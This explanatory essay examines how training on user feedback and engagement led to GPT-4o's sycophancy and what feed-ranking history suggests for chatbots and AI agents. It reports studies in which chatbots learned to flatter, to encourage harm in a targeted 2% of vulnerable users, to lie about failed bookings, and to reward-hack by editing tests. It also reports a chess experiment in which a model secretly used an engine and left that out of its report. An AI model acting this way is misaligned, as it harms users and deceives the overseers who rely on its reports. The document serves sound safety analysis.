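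The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. According to the reporters, it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers had doubts, but says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning sounds vaguer in OpenAI's account than in the employees' account.

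OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unfavorable impressions and completed the launch on April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, including praise for a café that would serve soggy cereal. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version.

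OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account in May added that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply a lead of 0.20 points over a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

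### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B test compared versions of the model on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Since OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, more thumbs-up would mainly have confirmed that the training worked. Whether users returned each day was a more independent measure, but it doesn't distinguish a useful assistant from a flattering one.

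The test may well have accurately measured what most users liked. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who weren't a random sample, and flattery that looks ridiculous in a screenshot can be pleasant to receive. The best argument against the update is that people can enjoy agreement that harms them. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

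Serious harm to a few users would also have barely changed the averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A test group of 100,000 would include about 70 such users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could hardly affect the result, and some of them might have been among the users who liked the model most.

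The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. OpenAI replaced it by going back to the version from late March, which was also a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This evidence doesn't establish that training on user feedback caused any particular crisis, and people in distress may also use chatbots more.

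### How these cases differ from changes to a feed

In its launch decision, OpenAI, like Facebook in 2020, gave more weight to measurable use than to staff concerns that were harder to quantify. Meta's hearts are similar to the emoji reactions that Facebook once counted as five likes. But a feed depends on other people to write the posts. When Facebook rewarded comments, parties and publishers took months to adapt, and no A/B test could show the result. A chatbot adapts during training, so the heart-trained chatbot was already writing farewells when Han and colleagues tested it, and they could count them. An A/B test can therefore reveal more about a chatbot than about a feed, if someone measures the right thing.

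A chatbot can also go further in the wrong direction than a feed, because it can write flattery about a user's own business plan or her side of a quarrel, rather than only showing her flattering posts that somebody has already written. Chatbot conversations are private, so publishers and researchers can't watch them change as they could with posts on Facebook.

OpenAI undid its mistake in about a day by restoring an older model, whereas Facebook took more than two years to reduce the weight on anger to zero. But Facebook could change that one number without changing the rest of its formula. A reward used in training affects the whole model, so removing its effects means retraining or returning to an older version, which loses the newer version's other improvements.

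Chatbot developers have a clear advantage in that they can reward accurate and useful replies from the start, using annotators' judgments. YouTube added its penalty for borderline videos seven years after it adopted watch time. However, both chatbot cases already included a reward for accuracy and usefulness, and the new signal weakened its protection in both.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before launches and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. Its next major model, GPT-5, came out that August and was less flattering. In OpenAI's targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 report on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free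 users and 75% among paying users.

These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the tests and has since replaced GPT-5. Anthropic has published figures on how often its chatbot, Claude, is sycophantic when people ask for personal guidance. Its classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted in May 2026 by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

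The two companies' percentages aren't comparable, because one set comes largely from tests designed to provoke flattery and the other from ordinary conversations. Anthropic's breakdown is still useful because it shows that the average can be low even when the rate on particular subjects is high. In a quarrel between partners, for example, the chatbot usually gets only one side's account and has no correct answer to check its reply against.

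Some users' impressions are less favourable. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (September 2026), they said ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but a journalist who tried five ways of provoking flattery disagreed. Neither the complaints nor the five informal tests can establish how common the behaviour is.

In early 2026, users complained that ChatGPT ended replies with clickbait-like teasers for what it could tell them next, and some suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep them talking. Particle.news (2026) reports that a March update reduced endings such as "you'll never believe". The complaints don't establish what caused the habit. Meta's training on heart reactions produced the opposite habit, which suggests that "training on engagement" is too broad a description to predict how a chatbot will behave.

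User feedback can also help fix such problems. When OpenAI launched the same model earlier that month, it wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks and that the new model directly reflected feedback from users.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people and reported that many objected because they found the newer model less understanding. Their clicks, visits and survey answers would all have favoured GPT-4o. Asking users what they value helped platforms demote clickbait, but it doesn't settle what to do when people sincerely value an attachment that may be bad for them.

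### What developers say they optimize for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This inference has the same weakness as Mark Zuckerberg's similar one about time on Instagram.

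Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was willing to launch GPT-5, a less flattering model, but the launch increased the pressure to win people back.

In December 2025, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that these signals included one-click feedback, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on it. The approach had greatly increased daily users of GPT-4o, and one person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". Feed-ranking teams usually report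 gains of a fraction of a percent, so the temptation to train on user signals is greater for chatbots.

Han and colleagues at Meta list retention, engagement and trust as signals they hope to use in training future chatbots. They warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply. The same difficulty led feed designers to use proxies.

OpenAI changed its main company goal in December 2026. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff to focus on "time-discounted revenue", which counts expected future income at its value today. Brockman described weekly users as only a proxy for revenue, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg,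 *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). By December 2026 it had 1.2 billion, and OpenAI still planned to increase the number.

How much this goal protects users' long-run interests depends on the discount rate. A payment of $100 in two years is worth about $83 today at a rate of 10% a year, and about $44 at 50%. A company that heavily discounts the future has less reason to avoid a delayed loss like the one in Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms. Brockman told staff that two years is an extremely long time in AI and that most projects should aim for a shorter period, such as six months.

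The memo sets a company goal, so it doesn't determine which rewards OpenAI uses in training or which results can block a launch. Brockman also wrote that the company should resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). The source of the revenue may matter more than the slogan. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another hour of conversation, which uses OpenAI's computing power. Advertising, which the company says is growing rapidly, usually earns more the longer people stay.

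## What carries over to AI agents

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI in general from social media feeds before ChatGPT existed. The value alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to act according to the values of whoever it acts for. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) treat recommender systems as a version of this problem that companies already face. A ranking system optimizes for something measurable, such as clicks, on behalf of people who want something broader.

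Stray and colleagues found that companies usually respond to a problem such as clickbait by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled, then adjusting the ranking to show less of whatever it flags. This has worked fairly well for clickbait, but each round takes months or years and starts only after someone at the company notices a problem. A fix can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

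Stray (2020) analysed the changes at Facebook and YouTube in detail and proposed that companies monitor established measures of well-being. Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric seemed to follow this approach. The 2021 paper calls it "an explicit proxy for well-being" and notes that no results were public. Documents leaked later that year showed no measurable gain in well-being, so the case is better evidence of the problem than of monitoring well-being as a remedy.

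Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, two of the paper's co-authors, make a bolder claim in the essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They think the strongest reason to work on recommenders is that progress would probably help align general-purpose AI. How much it would help depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

### Rankers and agents compared

| | Feed ranking system | AI agent |
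|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Orders existing posts | Writes text, runs code, uses websites and other tools |
| Length of task | One score per post, in a fraction of a second | Often many steps over minutes or hours |
| Source of the options | Producers | Mostly the agent itself |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds for clicks, months for retention | Seconds or minutes for a software test, months for effects on a person |
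| Can anyone check success? | Rarely, since no feed is the correct one | Often in mathematics and programming, rarely in personal advice |
| Influence on the user | Through the choice of posts | Through conversation adapted to that user |
| Influence on the measurement | Only by changing what people do | Sometimes directly, by changing the tests or files that determine its score |

Like a chatbot, an agent learns its responses to a reward during training, so its developer can observe many of them before launch. But the developer has far more possible behaviours to check than with a feed.

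Agents can also practise more easily than recommenders can. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) points out that showing someone an item changes her state, so a recommender can't try several items on the same person in the same state. Its solution is to train against a simulated user whose history stays fixed. A developer can just reset a coding agent's files and have it attempt the same task a thousand times. The repetition helps the agent learn faster, including how to exploit a flaw in the reward.

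Companies are training recommenders more like agents. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, at first with a reward model. The team considered the reward model susceptible to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not want. Training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with the reward model. Using actual behaviour removes the reward model's errors, but the system is still pursuing a proxy for what users value.

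### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender can raise engagement by learning what users like or by changing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by simulating users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw.

In the simulation, a user's tastes and each item are directions on a circle, and an item is more engaging the closer it is to the user's tastes. All users started with similar tastes. The researchers made users choose more predictably if their tastes were in two other parts of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another maximized total engagement over a series of recommendations.

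The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. A third recommender maximized the sum of all three scores, which penalized it for changing their tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
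| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items they would not have valued before. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%. Even the recommender that didn't plan ahead shifted users' tastes somewhat.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which changing people would increase the system's reward, and they write that nobody has measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not that YouTube or Facebook acted on it. The penalty would also discourage changes that people might welcome, such as a growing interest in classical music.

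When a person's preferences change, it is also unclear which ones should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. The total after three is +100, so a system that maximizes the total will make him a believer. A system that always follows his initial preferences will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. The researchers compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

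### Manipulating the users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to manipulate people to get good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

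In one setting, users wanted the chatbot to encourage them to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic shows why a small group is enough. Suppose users give +1 to replies they like and −1 to replies they dislike:

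| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages harm with everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encourages harm only with the 2% | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart scores highest by being honest. If it can tell them apart, it will gain another 0.04 points by targeting the 2%, which would appear as a small improvement in a launch test.

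Standard safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the examples. In the booking setting, a second model also removed harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

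These experiments used small models and simulated users. The main version also gave the chatbot a description of the vulnerable users as gullible, although the result held without it. Training on real people's ratings in such situations would be expensive and ethically difficult. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants in the United States, Britain and India that separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics changed what people believed and did.

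In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, again on simulated ratings, and found that the danger depends heavily on the setting. When the chatbot played a therapist and read an explicit description of the user, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). When it was a general assistant and had to infer vulnerability from a user's writing style, larger models exploited vulnerable users more (+0.81). Telling the general assistant it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm.

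Safety training helped in the therapist setting. Two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two did little harm. But most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would turn harmful, and some models that initially treated both groups alike ended up behaving very differently from one another. A developer therefore has to test the model again after training on feedback, with users and tasks like those it will encounter.

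### Rewards that software can check

Developers don't have to depend on users' opinions when software can check the result. For example, they can reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. Flattery can't affect the test results, but passing the tests is still a proxy for having a working program. An agent may be able to pass by editing the tests or by writing code that handles only the cases they cover.

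Shortcuts can spread quickly even if they are rare at first. Suppose an agent tries one in 2% of its attempts. The shortcut passes the tests 95% of the time, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If the developer repeatedly retrains the agent to imitate its successful attempts, the odds of a shortcut after $n$ rounds are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.30}\right)^n$$

After five rounds, the agent uses the shortcut in 87% of its attempts. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the figure would be 2.6%. Flawed tests are therefore most dangerous on tasks that the agent can't yet do well. This kind of training also can't reinforce a shortcut that the agent never tries, so earlier safety training can protect a model by making it less likely to try the shortcut.

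Learning to exploit tests may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Eshuijs and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned reward hacking on real training tasks also behaved worse on safety tests and realistic agent tasks. Several remedies worked, including "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so it doesn't learn to associate the shortcut with misconduct. But the developer published few details of the models and their training, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the result.

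Capable agents still take shortcuts that their instructions seem to rule out. In an experiment from *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra played 20 games of chess after reading that the test measured "your ability" at the game. It used a chess engine that was available on the computer in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not disclose in its final report that it had used the engine. The experiment doesn't show what in Astra's training led to this behavior.

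### Practices for developers

Long holdouts would help detect delayed damage from chatbots and agents that people use every day. An agent that flatters people or makes them dependent could do such damage, as Facebook's formula with fewer quality terms did. But AI models improve so quickly that users in a two-year holdout would be stuck with an obsolete model, and the comparison would mostly measure the models' general progress.

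A developer could instead train two versions of each new model that differ in only one reward, and keep both in use for several months. The extra training doesn't necessarily require much computing. Each version of Meta's heart-reaction chatbot took one to two days to train on 256 processors, according to Han and colleagues. Larger models would require more, and the developer would have to maintain both versions and leave some users with the one it believes is worse.

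Some measures should be kept out of training so that developers can use them to check whether optimizing the others has gone wrong. When Facebook trained a model on survey answers, the rise in engagement was more informative than the rise in survey ratings, because the model wasn't trained on engagement. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted heart reactions to block bad launches, but only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

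Keeping a measure out of training means giving up data that could have improved the model. The measure can also become less reliable if the developer uses it to choose what to launch. If 20 versions are equally good and the developer picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. The developer then needs a fresh test of the chosen version.

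Developers can limit optimization by capping a reward, ending training early, or penalizing departures from the original model. Meta capped the bonus for videos that people said would bring them back, and its chatbot trained with the smallest weight on heart reactions lost much less helpfulness than the one with the largest. Limits lower the score on the proxy, as when the preference-shift simulation lost 30% of engagement, and some of that loss may be real value. Limits may also be insufficient. Meta's chatbot learned to add needless farewells despite a penalty for departing from the original model. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that rewarding only short-term results removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

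Someone should also be able to stop a launch because the product seems wrong, even if every metric looks good. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the company had no sycophancy test to confirm them. Partnership on AI argues more generally that a company needs qualitative research to discover what it should measure. Such vetoes would cause delays and false alarms. Employees also tend to notice problems that affect people like themselves, as Stray and colleagues point out, so a team in California might miss what bothers users in India. A temporary veto that gives the objectors a few weeks to test their concern would limit the delay and the influence of personal taste.

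Finally, developers can plan to revise the objective even if they don't yet know what is wrong with it. Facebook had no such plan when it adopted MSI, and it took more than two years to stop rewarding "angry" reactions. Scheduled reviews take staff time, and each change makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Revising a trained model's objective also requires knowing which reward caused the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

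Changing the reward may not be enough if other models have been trained on the outputs of the model that learned from the faulty reward. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbots' written reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded, often by claiming that harmful advice was good for the user. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, reports that three other models acquired a similar habit from training on the answers of a model that had it. Developers who revise an objective should therefore also check any models trained on the old model's outputs.

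### The case against the analogy

Sceptics can point out that outside experiments that changed a feed's ranking mostly found little or no effect on people's attitudes. If years of ranking by engagement barely changed what people believe, feeds give little support to the fear that AI agents will change what people want.

This is a good objection to the strongest claims about manipulation, whose best evidence still comes from simulations. It matters less for the other failures, because clickbait, misinformation and needless farewells are bad outcomes even if they don't change anyone's politics. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Some rankings do affect attitudes. Stanford HAI describes a study in which people felt less hostile towards the other party when their feed demoted or removed antidemocratic posts, and they were just as engaged.

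A second objection is that much of the harm depended on people's choices and business incentives. Political parties chose to write attacks, and executives chose to protect MSI. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that blaming technology is unlikely to solve a problem whose causes are social, and that platforms benefit from the belief that their algorithms are all-powerful because it impresses advertisers. Publishers don't compete to please an agent in the same way, so a sceptic would expect one of the main causes of the harm to be absent.

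But agents can take over the producers' role. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write advertisements, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. The rate of misleading or otherwise harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the most successful training method for social media, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so competition for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

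The business incentives carry over too, since AI companies also compete for users and revenue. The lessons about launch decisions may therefore apply more directly than the lessons about ranking formulas.

The most important difference is that people can tell an agent what they want, such as to find the cheapest refundable ticket and not to buy insurance, whereas in a feed this has to be inferred from clicks. Stray and colleagues say that many problems with recommenders are less severe when users express their intent clearly, as they do with a search engine. Better instructions also helped in Hoang's chess experiment. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games, and lost. Five games is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true rate of engine use as high as 45%, though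 that is still far below 100%.

Instructions don't remove the problem, though, because training can reward a model for ignoring them. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, and disinformation still rose in most cases. An instruction can also leave out something the user cares about, just as a metric can. The original chess prompt seemed clear until Astra interpreted it as allowing the engine.

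People also change their minds. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant still has to decide which to follow.
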